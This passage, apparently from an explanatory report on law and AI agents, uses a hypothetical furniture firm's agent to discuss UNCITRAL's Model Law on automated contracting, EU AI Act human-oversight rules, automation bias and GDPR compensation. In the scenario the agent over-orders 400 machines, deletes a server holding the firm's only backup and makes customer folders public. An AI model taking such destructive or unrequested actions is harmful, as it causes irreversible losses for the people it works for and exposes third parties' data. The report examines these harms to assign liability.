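Article 8 applies only if both conditions hold, and the parties can agree to exclude it. Suppose the furniture firm's agent reserves 400 machines for three years, although the firm has never used more than five. The supplier's account manager sees the order, remembers that the owner wants to spend less, and says nothing. The owner would have a good case under Article 8. It would not help if the supplier had no reason to suspect that the owner could not have expected the order, or if the supplier's standard terms excluded Article 8. A small firm is in a poor position to negotiate those terms.

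Deleting the server would also fail the test. The supplier received a valid instruction to remove an idle machine, a request customers make every day, and had no reason to know that the disk held the firm's only backup.

An approval could make the owner's position worse. A court would ask what the owner could reasonably have expected, and UNCITRAL explains that this does not depend on what they actually expected. If a confirmation prompt had plainly shown "400 machines, three years" and the owner had clicked yes without reading it, a court might well decide that the owner could have expected the order. Most people approve such prompts without much attention, so the click is weak evidence of what the owner understood, but it could still cause them to lose the right to get out of the order.

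A developer's warning that its agent makes mistakes might weaken a user's claim to have been surprised, because information about how a system works can affect what its user should expect. UNCITRAL adds that users may not easily understand such information, in which case it may not be decisive.

It is also unclear what a supplier "knew" if its software accepted the order and no employee saw it. During the drafting, someone suggested that a person's state of mind could show in how they designed and used an automated system. The commission decided to leave the matter to judges.

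So far the Model Law is mostly a guide to where contract law may go. UNCITRAL's table of countries that have enacted its model laws has no column for this one in the September edition (UNCITRAL, 2026), although a country may have adopted the rules without being listed. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade, which is also a template, covers automated contracting.

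Private bodies are drafting rules as well. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft contract terms for businesses, which the institute had not approved as of May.

### Human overseers and misplaced blame

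Lawmakers also try to prevent harm by putting a person in charge of an AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
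- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Even after those dates, an agent that trims a furniture shop's cloud bill would probably not count as high-risk.

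Article 14 at least accounts for the risk that human overseers will not exercise judgement, but knowing about automation bias does not eliminate it. The students who had passed a quiz on dangerous app permissions still approved more of them over the weeks. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that such overseers, nominally in charge of an automated system, may take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although that part protects the person rather than the machine. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close. Much of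 the blame fell on the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening.

An approval prompt can create the same problem, because it shows the command but not its effect. The log then records who approved deleting a server and when, but has no such entry for the developer's decision not to have the agent check the disk.

Ben Green (2022) makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 such policies and argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable and by letting agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. Governments have duties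 to citizens that a furniture shop does not, but Green's demand for evidence applies just as well to a company that relies on approval prompts to make its agent safe.

One argument for holding the user responsible is that someone has to answer for the result, and the user chose to delegate. The furniture firm wanted a lower bill, picked the agent, gave it credentials and would have kept the savings. If firms could avoid responsibility by showing that they had not understood their agents, they would have a reason to learn less about them. UNCITRAL likewise starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of the automated systems it uses in trade.

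This is a good argument for making the firm pay people it has harmed, but a weaker one for blaming whoever approved the action. In a larger company, that person might be a junior employee who did not choose the agent, could not change its settings and had to answer 200 prompts in a morning. The company can compensate the customers without treating the employee as the cause. The argument does not excuse the developer, who also chose to sell the agent and may have been able to prevent the loss more cheaply than any user.

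### Who would pay at the furniture firm

The lost discount is the simplest case. The account manager was entitled to end it and the agent did what the owner wanted, so the firm bears the cost and probably has no claim against anyone.

The firm no longer has a record of the missing orders, but customers who paid that day still have contracts with it, so it must deliver the furniture or refund them. Under Article 10 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, a business generally cannot excuse a breach merely because it used an automated system. The firm could try to recover its costs from the developer by arguing that a competent agent would have stopped and phoned the owner. The result would depend on the contract between them, any limits to the developer's liability, and whether a court considers those limits fair.

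The backup raises the same questions, and it is also difficult to prove what it was worth. The new EU product liability directive, which Rida points out expressly covers software, will be little help here because it applies only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, compensates individuals rather than companies, and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes.

Unlike the owner, the customers whose records the agent exposed did not delegate anything or see a prompt. The owner had no power to waive their claims, so even if the owner's clicks authorized the agent, that is no defense against a customer's claim for compensation.

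Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, someone harmed by a breach of its rules can claim compensation from the business that decided how and why to use their data. The business avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The furniture firm would find that hard to prove, because it gave the agent the power to make folders public and had no safeguard to stop it. The customer must still show some damage, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. The outcome is less predictable in the United States, where courts disagree about when exposure alone counts as an injury.

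A direct claim against the agent's developer is more uncertain. Desai and Riedl suggest that product liability fits better than agency law when an AI agent harms a third party. But product liability developed to cover injuries and damaged property, and under the new EU directive a privacy violation alone is not grounds for compensation. A customer would probably have to claim from the firm, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. What the owner understood when approving the changes might affect how the two companies divide the cost, but it should not reduce what the customer receives.
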